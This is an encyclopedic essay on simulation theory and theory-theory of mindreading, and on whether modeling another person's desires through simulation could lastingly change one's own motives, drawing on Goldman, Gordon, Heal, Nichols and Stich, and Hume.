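# Simulation theory of mindreading and whether modeling another's values changes one's own motives

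## How people predict one another: simulation and theory

Simulation theory is a view in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science about how people understand one another. According to simulation theory, people work out what someone else will think, feel or do mainly by running their own mental processes on the states they assume that person is in. Defenders of its main rival, theory-theory, hold that people infer these things from a body of mostly tacit knowledge about minds. Both are accounts of *mindreading*, which means representing another person's beliefs, desires and feelings, and predicting behavior from them. Researchers also call this ability folk psychology, mentalizing or "theory of mind", though the last name can wrongly suggest a commitment to theory-theory.

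People read minds in this sense all day, mostly without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the local store. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just left the house, predict where he is heading, and meet him there. The dispute is over how people get from Steve's belief and desire to the prediction, not whether they can.

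### One chess move, explained twice

Suppose a chess player wants to predict her opponent's next move. According to simulation theory, she temporarily adopts her opponent's view of the position and aim of winning with the black pieces, then uses the same decision-making capacity she uses to choose her own moves. If she decides, say, to retreat the knight, she attributes that decision to her opponent rather than acting on it, and expects the knight to move.

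On the theory-theory account, the player predicts her opponent's move by applying general principles she knows about people. One candidate is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the law of the practical syllogism: if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to perform that action. Her opponent wants to save the queen and believes that bringing back the knight will do so, so her opponent will bring back the knight. The player reasons about a decision without making one, even in pretense. She may not be able to state the principle, just as a fluent speaker may not be able to state the rules of grammar.

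The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, critics of simulation theory, supplied the standard comparison in *Folk Psychology* (1992). An engineer who wants to know how a new airplane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from its specifications and aerodynamic theory, or build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. The second method also takes a little theory, because the engineer has to know which properties of the airplane to copy, but most of the answer comes from observing the model.

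An engineer can also try both methods in her head. She can memorize the textbook and do the calculation mentally. But if she imagines a model in a wind tunnel, she has no model to look at, and can only imagine its behavior correctly by drawing on what she knows about airplanes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point against simulation theory in 1987. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind can predict only what their knowledge of bridges allows, and Dennett asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. The usual reply is that a person who wants to predict another person already has a working human mind to use as the model. If that mind starts from similar states and runs in a similar way, it should arrive at a similar result, whether or not its owner knows how it works.

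This is also why simulation theorists think that simulating others takes fewer resources than theorizing about them. Robert Gordon, a founder of the theory, asks in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* why a system would develop a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in for them.

### Where the two theories came from

The idea that people understand others by putting themselves in their place is old, and simulation theorists have found versions of it in David Hume's and Adam Smith's work on sympathy. But according to Gordon's *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025), most philosophers and psychologists since the 1960s had assumed that people rely on a theory. The modern debate began in 1986, when Gordon and Jane Heal published separate papers criticizing that assumption and proposing simulation instead. Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989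 and became simulation theory's most influential defender. In 1992, the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended the opposing view, arguing that children come to understand minds much as scientists develop theories, by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses. Other theory-theorists think much of this knowledge is innate, but agree that it guides people's predictions.

### Running offline on pretend inputs

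Stich and Nichols meant to refute simulation theory, but they gave one of the clearest descriptions of the mental machinery it requires. In their deliberately simplified picture, a person has a store of beliefs, some from perception and some from inference, and a store of desires, some of which arise from bodily needs such as thirst. A decision-making system uses both to produce a decision and sends it to a set of action controllers, which move the body.

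Simulation needs two changes to this arrangement. The first is to disconnect the decision-making system from the action controllers, so that its decisions don't lead to action. A mental process that runs without its usual effect on action runs *offline*. The second is to replace the predictor's own beliefs and desires with *pretend inputs*, which are imagined beliefs and desires that match the other person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank, who stands outside a café, wants a beer, believes that he can buy one inside, and decides to go in, which he does. Someone at home who doesn't want a beer can imagine wanting one and standing outside the café, and will reach an imagined decision to go in but, all else being equal, will stay at home.

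The prediction will tend to be right if the two people's decision-making systems work alike and the pretend inputs are close to what the other person really believes and wants. The same procedure can also explain behavior. Stich and Nichols suggest that when a stranger in a restaurant starts speaking to a diner in a foreign language, the diner can try out different pairs of beliefs and desires until one produces a decision to do the same. The stranger might speak no other language and have a question, or might hope to impress. People can also use the procedure to predict their own behavior, for example by feeding in the pretend belief that there is a burglar in the basement and seeing what they decide to do.

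*Simulation Theory*, an encyclopedia entry by Goldman (2005), lists three differences between this procedure and theorizing. First, the predictor relies on no belief about how mental states cause behavior. Second, the predictor creates make-believe states, which a theorizer does not need. Third, the predictor takes a mental system whose standard use is deciding what to do and uses it to predict what someone else will do. Philosophers call this *reuse*.

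Recent evidence indicates that people can make decisions from a pretend state of mind, at least when the mind is their own. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) had 1,001 adults play Battleship or Hangman. In some rounds, players could see the solution but were told to play as if they had not seen it. When pretending, they needed about 16 guesses in Battleship, nearly the same as in honest play, and made about one extra mistake in Hangman. They also overacted slightly, which the researchers take as a sign that people consult a simplified model of their own minds. The results complicate both simulation and theory accounts, because the players did generate decisions from pretended ignorance, but a simplified model of a mind is arguably closer to a theory than to the mind's own machinery.

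### Keeping two people's states apart

Running a simulation offline stops the simulated decision from turning into action, but it does not by itself keep the predictor's states separate from the other person's. Simulation theorists call this separation *quarantine*. It requires the predictor to keep their own beliefs and desires out of the simulation, and to keep the simulated ones out of their own beliefs and motives.

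Most of the early discussion was about the first direction. If you try to predict how an acquaintance will vote by simply imagining yourself in the voting booth, you will predict a vote for the candidate you prefer. To predict anything else, you have to set aside your own preferences and use different ones, which you might gather from things the acquaintance has said. This takes effort, so simulation theorists expect people to fail at it fairly often and to attribute their own states to others. Psychologists call this error *egocentric bias*. One well-known form affects experts. *Under influence* (De Vignemont and Mercier, 2013) cites an example in which business experts had to predict the earnings forecasts that less-informed people would make, and failed to discount what they themselves knew.

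The second direction has drawn attention more recently and matters more for what follows. De Vignemont and Mercier argue that if people understand others by simulating them, confusion should be possible in both directions, so a person may also mistake the other's belief for their own. They call this influence *altercentric bias*.

Theory-theory gives less reason to expect it. Suppose that you know some gold lies buried on the east side of a yard, and you also know that somebody else thinks it is on the west side. Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing "quarantined" metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, use this case to separate two ways of keeping track of the other person's mistake. You might hold a belief about that person's belief, which psychologists call a *metarepresentation*. Its subject is a state of somebody's mind, and it gives you no reason to dig in the west.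 Or you might simulate the mistake by imaginatively adopting it. You then have a pretend belief about the gold itself, with the same subject as your real one, and it could pull your own digging westward. (When Samuel and colleagues tested this with a ball in a sandbox, they found such a pull in two studies and none in a third, larger one.)

The same distinction applies to desires. Someone can believe that Ann wants tea without wanting any themselves. A pretend desire for tea, if such a thing exists, is closer to a real desire, and something has to keep it from becoming one.

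### Goldman's three stages and Gordon's objection

A simulated decision is not yet a prediction about anybody. Goldman's account of the remaining steps, which he set out most fully in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, has three stages:

1. **Simulate.** The chess player runs her decision-making on the pretend inputs and ends up with a pretend decision to bring back the knight.
2. **Introspect.** She detects this state in herself and classifies it as a decision. Goldman thinks of introspection as something like an inner sense, which registers the neural properties of a state and delivers its type.
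3. **Attribute.** She judges that her opponent will decide to bring back the knight.

For Goldman, only the third stage is mindreading proper, and the first two cause it. In *Simulation Theory*, Goldman writes that the person who imagines a state for this purpose "marks" it as belonging to the other. The mark presumably helps with quarantine, since a pretend desire that lost its mark would be hard to distinguish by introspection from a desire of one's own.

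Gordon has never accepted this picture. He thinks the player becomes her opponent in imagination, roughly as an actor becomes a character, rather than examining her own state and then transferring it to her opponent. Within the pretense, the word "I" already refers to the opponent. Goldman replies that nobody literally turns into anybody else, and that being in a state in imagination does not amount to believing that another person is in it.

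In his latest statement of the theory, Gordon goes further and proposes that a single planning system plans a person's own actions and, at the same time, works in reverse to search for the goals and reasons behind other people's actions. By default it uses the same inputs for both. If a woman steps around a puddle, an onlooker does not need to think about what she believes or wants, because the puddle is there for both of them and is reason enough to step around it. The mind makes a correction only when this default fails, for instance when a man engrossed in his phone walks straight into the puddle. The onlooker then has to leave the puddle out of the inputs used to explain his behavior.

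Gordon extends this to desires. In the earlier chapter, he writes that the same coding can serve as a person's own desire to avoid puddles and as the other person's. Self and other therefore start out undivided on his account, whereas on Goldman's they are separate as long as the marks stay on. In Gordon's view, people begin by treating their own wants as everyone's and revise from there. Nothing in this implies that the revisions change what they want for themselves, though the lack of an initial division might suggest that they could take on another's wants more easily.

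### Imagination and mirroring

The chess player chooses to simulate, is at least partly aware of doing so, and doesn't need to be looking at anything to do it. Goldman calls this *high-level* simulation and thinks imagination directs it. Simulation theorists also recognize a *low-level* kind, which is typically automatic and unconscious and starts when a person perceives something, such as a grimace.

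Low-level simulation entered the debate after a chance discovery in a laboratory in Parma, Italy. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues were recording from single neurons in a part of the macaque brain that is active when the monkey grasps things. They noticed that some of these neurons also fired when the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter do the grasping. These became known as mirror neurons, and in 1998 Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese proposed that they might be a basis for simulation. Later work suggested something similar for human emotions. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Wicker and colleagues showed people films of disgusted faces and then had them inhale foul smells. The left anterior insula responded preferentially to both.

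Researchers dispute how much mirroring contributes to mindreading. Some critics think it follows the understanding of an action rather than producing it. Even the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe, a firm opponent of simulation theory, accepts that the mirror system gives people some information about simple actions and a few basic emotions, but in *Against Simulation* (2005) she denies that people simulate one another's beliefs. High-level simulation is probably more important for understanding values, because mirroring needs something to see or hear, and much of what a person cares about over months or years never shows on their face.

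### A mixture in unknown proportions

Few researchers now think that either theory explains all mindreading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consensus by 2017 was that both simulation and theorizing play important roles, but the evidence did not establish what those roles were. Some cases clearly call for one or the other. Anyone who knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can infer without simulation that he is happy. Heal proposes that people simulate when one thought leads rationally to another, as when someone who wants sushi decides to phone a sushi restaurant, but that they need a theory to predict what a drug will do to someone's state of mind.

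The two methods can also combine within a single prediction. Goldman suggests that a person might first simulate what they would do themselves and then correct the result using what they know about how the other person differs. By 2003, Nichols and Stich had moved to a hybrid view that includes some simulation. Goldman claims only that mindreading is "often" a matter of simulation, and he declined to say how often.

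How much people rely on each method matters because simulation involves the predictor's own decision-making in a way that theorizing does not. When the chess player theorizes, she forms beliefs about what her opponent wants. When she simulates, she takes on her opponent's aims in pretend form and runs them through the same decision-making process she uses to choose her own actions. This seems harmless in chess, since she finishes the game still wanting her own side to have won. But people also spend years predicting a spouse or an employer whose values differ from theirs. If they do this by simulation, do the other person's values affect their own motives?

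## What counts as simulation, and whether desires can be simulated

*Spillover* is a change in a person's own motives that comes from modeling another person's. Whether simulating other people can cause it depends partly on what simulation is. Researchers have used the word "simulation" for so many things that Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, concluded that it picks out no theoretically interesting category. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, welcomed Heal's agreement on this point. For spillover, it matters whether people predict others with the same mental machinery they use to make their own decisions, and whether they feed that machinery anything like a desire.

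### Resemblance, reuse, or both

Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana while Ben, in another room, visualizes one. It seems natural to say that Ben's mental image simulates Lisa's visual experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to test several definitions of simulation. The first and simplest is that one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in some significant respects. These might include its content, its role in the person's thinking, what it feels like, or the brain activity behind it.

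Resemblance is symmetric, so if Ben's image resembles Lisa's experience, her experience also resembles his image. Yet nobody thinks that Lisa simulates Ben's daydream by looking at a banana. In 2006, Goldman therefore added the condition that the simulating state must also fulfill one of its own functions by resembling the other state. Visual images plausibly have the function of resembling visual experiences, but visual experiences don't have the function of resembling images, so only Ben counts as simulating.

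The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that this definition still doesn't separate simulation from theorizing. Rosanna, a hypothetical "super-reasoner", knows so much about vision that she can build a mental image of a banana from that knowledge alone, without using her visual system. Her image resembles Lisa's experience as closely as Ben's does and serves the same function, so Goldman's definition counts it as a simulation. But Rosanna produced it by drawing on a body of information, which is how theory-theorists think people read minds.

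Hurley proposed defining simulation in terms of reuse. On her definition, Ben's image simulates Lisa's experience because the same type of mechanism produced both, serving its primary function in Lisa (seeing) and a secondary one in Ben (visualizing). A mechanism here is a physical structure, such as a part of the brain, not the task it performs or the steps it follows. Rosanna's image came from her reasoning rather than her visual system, so it isn't a simulation.

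Goldman also had a counterexample to defining simulation as reuse alone. If Ben visualizes the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, he is reusing his visual system, but it would be bizarre to say that he is simulating what she sees. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, and later Goldman himself, favored definitions that require the two states to resemble each other and the same type of mechanism to produce both, through its primary use in one case and through reuse in the other.

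Even the combined definition lets in some odd cases. If Napoleon pictured a red apple one night in 1815, his image would count as simulating the experience of everyone who has seen a red apple since. Defenders can accept this by arguing that images of red apples in general simulate experiences of red apples in general. Fisher (2006), in *Does simulation theory really involve simulation?*, instead treats simulation as a particular way of using one process to learn about another. Napoleon was not trying to learn about anyone, so his image presumably wouldn't count. For spillover, though, what Napoleon's visual system was doing matters much more than who else was looking at an apple.

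### A mind with two decision mechanisms

Heal thinks that a definition of simulation should make no commitment about mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her objection with an imaginary mind that has two decision-making mechanisms. One takes real beliefs and desires and produces decisions, while the other follows exactly the same principles but takes only imagined beliefs and desires and produces only imagined decisions. When this person imagines wanting a beer outside a café, the second mechanism goes through the same steps the first would and produces an imagined decision to go in. This looks like simulation, even though the person isn't reusing the mechanism that makes real decisions.

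In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994), Heal imagines predicting how another person's heart will respond to three flights of stairs by unhooking one's own heart and feeding it pretend inputs. She suggests it might be safer to carry a spare heart for this, and someone could likewise carry a spare mind for predicting other people. Heal points out that, by a test Stich and Nichols proposed in 1992, the owner of a spare mind predicts others by theory, because the information comes from outside the system they use for practical reasoning, while someone who unhooks their only mind to make the same prediction is not using theory. She doubts that anything very central to the philosophy of mind could depend on this difference.

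In her own version of simulation theory, Heal claims that the ability to think about someone's thoughts on a subject is an extension of the ability to think about the subject itself, so anyone who predicts what a banker will conclude about interest rates has to think about interest rates. Heal (2003), in *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, separates this claim, which she considers knowable without experiments, from the empirical hypothesis that people run their mental machinery offline. Brain scans showing that hypothetical and ordinary reasoning activate different areas might count against the offline hypothesis, but not against her claim.

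The difference Heal sets aside matters a great deal for spillover. If the same mechanism makes a person's own decisions and predicts other people's, any effect simulation has on it could carry over to the person's own decisions. A pretend desire might still be active when the person goes back to deciding for themselves, or long practice at deciding as someone else would might slightly change the mechanism. Neither has to happen, but reusing the mechanism provides a physical path for both.

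Resemblance alone provides no such path. Two clocks can show the same time without either affecting the other. Heal's two-mechanism mind would simulate other people, in her sense, as fully as anyone does, but it would have no shared mechanism through which a simulated desire could influence its owner's own desires. Its owner could still come to want something new after predicting someone, for instance by learning that a colleague loves sailing and deciding to try it. But someone who had worked out the colleague's tastes by theory could make the same decision, so the new desire would not be an effect of simulation.

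Currie and Ravenscroft give two reasons to think the human mind has one mechanism for real and imagined inputs rather than two. It is the simpler hypothesis, and people combine imagined beliefs with real ones. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and really believes that people in France speak French, will conclude within the imagining that people in Rome speak French. A mechanism that accepted only imagined inputs couldn't use the real belief. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a second mechanism might be able to consult a person's real beliefs without being able to change them, and spillover requires imagined states to change real ones.

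The best evidence for reuse comes from vision. Visualizing something engages some of the same brain areas as seeing it. Patients who have lost awareness of the left side of what they see also miss the left side of what they imagine, and some patients systematically mistake their mental images for things they are seeing, a failure of quarantine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little direct evidence that people reuse the machinery that forms their beliefs. Brain studies of how people value rewards for themselves and for others bear more directly on desires.

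Gordon's theory, in which inputs are shared by default, requires a single mechanism that plans and interprets actions at once. As support, his 2025 restatement cites studies in which watching someone else's movement interfered with the observer's own, especially when the movement was directed at a visible goal. The interference suggests competition for the same resources, but it affected movement, and a person's movement can be disrupted without giving them a new desire.

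### The case for pretend desires

A shared mechanism can't pass on another person's desires if no desires, even pretend ones, go into it. Most philosophers accept that people can imagine in a way that works much like believing, as in the example of Rome. They disagree about whether there is a kind of imagining that works like desiring. Currie and Ravenscroft call it desire-like imagining, and Goldman calls it "make-desire". The most common name is *i-desire*, short for "imaginative desire", which comes from Doggett and Egan's *Wanting Things You Don't Want* (2007).

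Kind (2016) warns against two misreadings of i-desires in *Desire-Like Imagination*, a survey of the dispute. An i-desire, if it exists, is a kind of imagining that stands in for a desire, not a special kind of desire. Similarly, a child who points to a stuffed penguin and calls it her copilot is imagining this, not believing it. An i-desire is also not the same as imagining *that* one has a desire. Wanting ice cream is different from believing that one wants it, and i-desiring ice cream is likewise different from imagining that one wants it. Imagining that one wants ice cream is a thought about a desire, and it could go through a decision mechanism without anything playing the role of the desire itself.

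Doggett and Egan introduced i-desires mainly to explain games of make-believe and people's emotional responses to things they imagine, not to explain mindreading. In one of their examples, you are pretending to be a bank robber and feel moved to point your finger like a gun at the person playing the teller. You don't believe you are a robber, and presumably you don't want anyone's money. In a more famous example, many viewers of the television series *The Sopranos* hope that the mafia boss Tony Soprano escapes the police, though they would want a real mafia boss caught. Doggett and Egan think these viewers i-desire his escape but don't desire it.

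Mindreading provides a separate argument. In Kind's example, Stefanie is playing the board game Settlers of Catan and needs to predict where her opponent will build. One site produces wheat and ore, and the other produces wood and brick. To predict his choice, she also needs to consider which resources he wants. She can't rely on her own desire for wood and brick, because he is in a different position. She therefore has to simulate his desires as well as his beliefs.

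The chess player from the previous section is an even clearer example. Roelofs (2021), in *Longings in Limbo*, observes that the player's opponent, in wanting to win, wants her to lose. If she recreates his desire in order to see the board as he does, the recreated state can't be one of her own desires, because it opposes what she wants. She may also feel none of the pleasure that goes with it, since spotting a winning move for her opponent dismays her.

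These examples show that people have to represent desires they don't share, but not that they have to do it by having an imitation of the desire. A player can know that her opponent wants her to lose in the same way that she knows he is left-handed.

### The case that a belief is enough

Nichols and Stich describe a case in which someone predicts another person's thoughts without being able to think them. Pam belongs to an exotic New Age religion and has many beliefs about karma, "kongs" and "bekongs". Jack is an atheist who finds all of this unintelligible. A friend tells him three of Pam's beliefs about a man named Sam and asks whether she also believes that Sam will lose his "Clear". Jack has no idea. He then hears four more of her beliefs, mostly general rules about how kongs and bekongs affect people, and works out that she does. Jack can't simulate Pam's beliefs, because the sentences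 that express them mean nothing to him, but he can make the prediction using only his beliefs *about* her beliefs.

Nichols and Stich were arguing against Heal's claim that predicting someone's thoughts requires thinking about the same subject, but the same reasoning seems to apply to desires. If Jack can predict a conclusion from beliefs he can't entertain, Stefanie can predict a move from a desire she doesn't share. She believes that her opponent wants ore and that people who want ore build where they can get it, so without wanting ore herself, even in pretense, she can conclude that he will build there.

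Heal replied that Jack still has something in common with Pam, since he follows the logic of her beliefs. Jack also needed an informant to list Pam's premises and the rules that connect them. Almost nobody gets such a list for a spouse, yet people predict their spouses fairly well. The example shows that beliefs about another person's mind can be enough for prediction, but it gives much less reason to think that people usually rely on them alone.

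Nichols and Stich also deny that make-believe requires pretend desires. As Kind explains their view, a child pretending to be a dog really wants to behave as a dog would, and uses her beliefs about dogs to do it. *Imaginary desires* (Davis, 2015), a doctoral thesis that considers mindreading as well as pretense and fiction, concludes that i-desires make the puzzles worse and that real desires explain them better.

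Kind also argues that people can usually tell whether they believe something or are only imagining it, but don't seem to have any way to tell whether they want something or only i-want it. If i-desires exist, people must often be wrong about their own minds. Roelofs agrees that the boundary is hard to find, and attributes this to a difference between beliefs and desires. A belief with no evidence behind it is defective, so people have a reason to keep track of which of their thoughts are imaginary. Desires need no such support, and "I just want to" is a good answer to why someone wants something. When a desire-like state has no obvious source, nothing about its origin indicates whether it is a real desire, and Roelofs thinks that many such states are neither clearly real nor clearly imaginary.

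If Roelofs is right, quarantine may be harder to maintain for desires than for beliefs. A pretend belief that was no longer marked as pretend would soon conflict with evidence, such as the absence of gold on the west side of the yard, while a pretend desire might then look like any other desire. But Roelofs's unclear cases come mainly from fiction, where people can't act on what they seem to want. Someone who predicts a murderer's next move by imagining wanting to kill can tell that the desire is imaginary, because it doesn't move them to do anything outside the exercise. The difference between real and imagined desires should also be easier to see when people spend money or choose a meal, because they have plenty of chances to act on those desires.

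Even supporters of i-desires disagree about how much these states can affect action. Currie describes them as "blocked off from behavior". Simulation theory needs this, because a person who simulates someone's desire for revenge does not go looking for a weapon. But Doggett and Egan's pretend bank robber does point a finger. Kind sees a tension here that supporters have not resolved. If the same kind of state can move people to act in one setting and not in another, something other than the state must determine whether it does.

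People may also be unwilling to take on some desires, even in imagination. Currie notes that readers will imagine almost any amount of cruelty in a story but balk at sharing a villain's delight in it. If the same is true outside fiction, then when someone's values disgust people, they may have to predict that person's behavior largely from beliefs about those values. Any effect on their own motives would then come more from modeling differences they don't mind, such as a spouse's taste in music or an employer's love of punctuality.

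### Ordering dinner for a friend

Maya hates blue cheese and her friend Tom loves it. Tom is late to meet her at a restaurant, and the waiter asks Maya what he will have. The options are gnocchi in a Gorgonzola sauce and roast chicken.

Maya might reach her answer through beliefs. She believes that Tom loves blue cheese, that the gnocchi has blue cheese in it, and that people tend to order what they love, so she concludes that he will order the gnocchi. The idea of eating it doesn't appeal to her at any point.

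She might also use a pretend desire. She imagines wanting something rich with blue cheese, adds what she knows about the menu, and uses her own decision-making process to choose a dish. This produces a pretend decision to order the gnocchi, which she attributes to Tom.

The answer is the same, so an observer can't tell from a correct prediction how Maya made it. The observer might learn more from a harder case, in which the gnocchi costs twice as much as the chicken and Tom is short of money. Maya is used to weighing appetite against price, so she might predict Tom's choice by simulation without knowing any rule about how people make that trade-off. To reason her way to an answer, she needs some idea of how much blue cheese is worth to Tom. But she needs that for the simulation too, because she can't judge from her own appetite how strong the pretend desire should be. She might base its strength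 on her love of chocolate, in which case any desire left over from the simulation might be for chocolate.

Maya could also combine the two methods. She could give her planning ability a problem ("What would get Tom the meal he likes best for under twenty dollars?") and rely on her belief about his tastes to define what counts as a solution. She would then reuse some of her own machinery without having a pretend desire. Planning Tom's dinner this way might make her better at it, but it would give her no imitation of his appetite to carry over to her own order. For modeling another person to change one's own motives, the mechanisms shared between predicting and deciding must therefore include those that produce desires.

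### Being Tom, or being Maya in Tom's chair

Maya could also make the familiar mistake of imagining herself in Tom's seat, reading the same menu, and deciding on the chicken. She would be simulating Tom's situation with her own tastes.

Gordon distinguishes two uses of imagination with the example of a Mr Tees. I can simulate myself in Mr Tees's situation, or I can simulate Mr Tees in his situation. The second requires what Gordon calls *recentering*, as in his example of a chess player who imagines being her opponent. Only someone who imagines being the other person takes on that person's values, because imagining oneself in the other's situation applies one's own values to new circumstances. This may still change what someone wants (a person might imagine a friend's job and discover that they would hate it), but it doesn't bring in anything the friend cares about.

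Goldman's simulator also takes on the other person's values, but only as desires she marks as pretend. Whether simulation changes her own motives therefore depends less on the disagreement between Goldman and Gordon than on whether she swaps her desires for the other person's at all while simulating.

In Gordon's earlier chapter on simulation, people gradually correct their guesses, moving from projecting *onto* another person toward projecting *into* that person's perspective. Maya might first guess that Tom will avoid the gnocchi, as she would. Then she remembers him finishing a plate of Stilton and changes that one input. She still assumes that he wants to eat soon and would prefer his food hot.

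Much everyday simulation may need no correction for differences in desires. Gordon asks whether a sprinter in the hundred meters will run around a puddle on the track or straight through it. He says he answers by consulting his own competing desires to stay dry and to win, and that which one prevails depends on the occasion, such as whether this is a practice run. He can predict what the sprinter will do without taking on any desire he lacked. On this account, people who want much the same things as their neighbors could simulate them all day and take on almost no new desires, while someone in Maya's position has to correct for Tom's tastes every time they eat together.

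## The argument from simulation to changed motives

Suppose that Maya and Tom eat together every week for years, and that Maya often has to guess what he will order. The argument that this could change her own tastes has five premises:

1. People predict others by reusing their own decision-making.
2. The inputs they use include the other person's values, in pretend form.
3. Quarantine is imperfect, so some of what they simulate escapes.
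4. What escapes reaches their own motives.
5. The change outlasts the simulation.

If all five premises are true, modeling what someone else values can lastingly change what the modeler wants. Each premise builds on the ones before it. Someone who thinks each is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones are true should give all five only about a one-in-three chance of being true together (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, because people also pick up tastes from advice, habit and wanting to fit in.

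### What simulation theory supplies

The best support for premise 1 is that mental mechanisms take a lot of resources to build and maintain, so evolution may have reused old ones for new functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this argument for the mechanisms that form beliefs, and it applies equally well to those that make decisions. Goldman adds that a single brain network is active when people remember their past, imagine their future, find their way around and take another person's perspective. This suggests that these activities share a capacity for imagination, but it is weaker evidence that they share a capacity for deciding.

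Theory-theorists object that people could reach the same predictions from what they know about minds. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1999 that even simulators need some of this knowledge, because they have to assume that other people are psychologically like them. One reply is that a simulation can work because people are alike, whether or not the simulator believes it. This dispute hardly matters for spillover, because Maya still runs her own decision-making to predict Tom even if she first has to assume that his mind works like hers. But if she predicts him from knowledge alone, the argument fails at its first step.

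Premise 2 is plausible because a simulator who never changed the inputs would keep making the same mistake. Maya, for example, would predict the roast chicken every week. However, she could correct her prediction using a belief about Tom's tastes instead of a pretend desire, and then she would have no pretend desire to copy.

Simulation theory takes the argument no further than these two premises. Goldman's version includes both, while a hybrid theory in which other people's desires enter the simulation only as beliefs about them includes just the first. (Heal's version doesn't strictly include even the first, since she makes no claim about mechanisms.) Simulation theory only has to explain how people predict one another, so its defenders can consistently hold that quarantine never fails, or that imagined desires vanish as soon as the imagining stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy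 warns that when philosophers call this kind of perspective-taking "empathy", the word implies no sympathy or benevolence.

### From a leak to a lasting motive

Simulation theorists expect quarantine to fail, but mostly through egocentric bias, as when Maya's own dislike of cheese affects her model of Tom. Premise 3 requires the opposite failure, in which Maya comes to love cheese herself because she modeled Tom's love of it. Evidence of egocentric bias isn't evidence of this second failure, though both could happen if the same mental effort keeps the two people's states apart. De Vignemont and Mercier's argument that confusion should run both ways is therefore the best theoretical support for premise 3.

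One objection to the argument is that people who took on the desires of everyone they predicted would be easy to exploit and hopeless in a fight. Evolution and experience should both have favored strong quarantine between simulated desires and one's own, at least where a leak would be harmful. There would be less pressure to prevent a leak that only affected someone's taste in cheese. If quarantine never leaks, people can simulate others' desires without ever adopting them, just as a chess player with the white pieces can imagine wanting black to win a hundred times in an evening without ever playing for black.

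The argument also requires that the states that escape quarantine include motives, which is premise 4. Maya might come away from simulating Tom with a belief that the gnocchi is well made, or a habit of noticing it on menus, and still not want any. Disgust offers some of the best support for premise 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the hypothesis that the mirrored response to a disgusted face evolved to help people learn from one another what to eat. If so, when a person sees someone grimace over a glass of milk and no longer wants the milk, the response has done its job and quarantine has not failed. But the response starts with a visible face and produces an aversion to something that might be harmful. It doesn't follow that imagining a friend's values and running one's own decision-making on them would do anything similar. If premise 4 is false, simulating others might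 bias people's judgments but would not change their aims.

The case for premise 5 rests mainly on repetition. If a couple predict each other's choices for thirty years, even a tiny effect could accumulate. But imagined states usually end when the imagining does, and if the couple's tastes converge, this may be because they have shared a kitchen and a circle of friends. Even if the effects never last, they could still matter when one decision closely follows another. For example, Maya might order for Tom and then order for herself while the thought of Gorgonzola still appeals to her.

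### One bar of chocolate

Even if all five premises are true, the kind of change they imply matters. Suppose Nora has never cared for chocolate and Omar loves it. Nora has spent a month working out which snacks he would choose, and one chocolate bar is now left in the cupboard.

Nora might feel a slight appetite as she imagines being Omar and lose it before she closes the cupboard door. This is only a *passing feeling*, and Omar gets the bar without Nora competing for it.

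She might instead start wanting chocolate for herself and go on wanting it when Omar is away. She would then have a *copied motive*, and the more faithfully she had copied his desire, the harder they would compete for the same bar. Omar would be worse off than when she understood his craving without sharing it.

If Nora has developed *concern for the other*, she wants Omar to have the bar, so she hands it over. She may do this even if she has also come to like chocolate a little.

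The last possibility is a *change in what she believes about herself*. After so much time imagining what it is like to enjoy chocolate, Nora might start to think of herself as someone who likes it, and say so on a questionnaire. But when Omar offers her half the bar, she finds that she doesn't want it. Her belief is not yet a real motive, though it could eventually lead to one, for instance if she starts buying chocolate because she thinks she likes it.

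These outcomes are easy to confuse. If there were two bars in the cupboard, Nora could take one and give Omar the other whether she had copied his desire, cared about him, or both. If there were only one, a copied desire would give her a reason to take it, while concern would give her a reason to leave it for him. If Omar then stopped wanting chocolate and started wanting licorice, Nora would still want chocolate if she had copied his old desire, but would look for licorice if she cared about what he wants.

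The outcome also depends on how quarantine fails. Omar would express his desire as "I get the chocolate". On Gordon's account, "I" refers to Omar only while Nora imagines being him, and on Goldman's, the simulated desire is marked as Omar's. If she loses track of whose desire it is, "I" means Nora, and she wants the chocolate for herself. To feel concern for Omar, she has to remember that he is the one who gets the chocolate and still be moved by his desire. This would take a very specific, partial failure of quarantine. Otherwise her concern must come from somewhere else, such as affection, and simulation only tells her what would please him, which a con artist could also use.

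### How another person's passion becomes one's own

Long before anyone wrote about quarantine, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a step-by-step account of how feelings pass from one person to another, which resembles premise 4. (He and Adam Smith called the process "sympathy", and neither used the word "empathy", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* points out.) In *Of the love of fame*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume says that an observer first infers another person's passion from outward signs, such as a facial expression, and so forms an idea of it. Hume thought that ideas have the same parts as felt experiences, which he called impressions, and differ from them only in force and liveliness. In his view, people always have an extremely lively impression of themselves, and some of this liveliness passes to anything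 they connect with themselves. If the other person is similar to the observer, lives nearby or belongs to the same family, the idea may become lively enough to turn into "the very passion itself".

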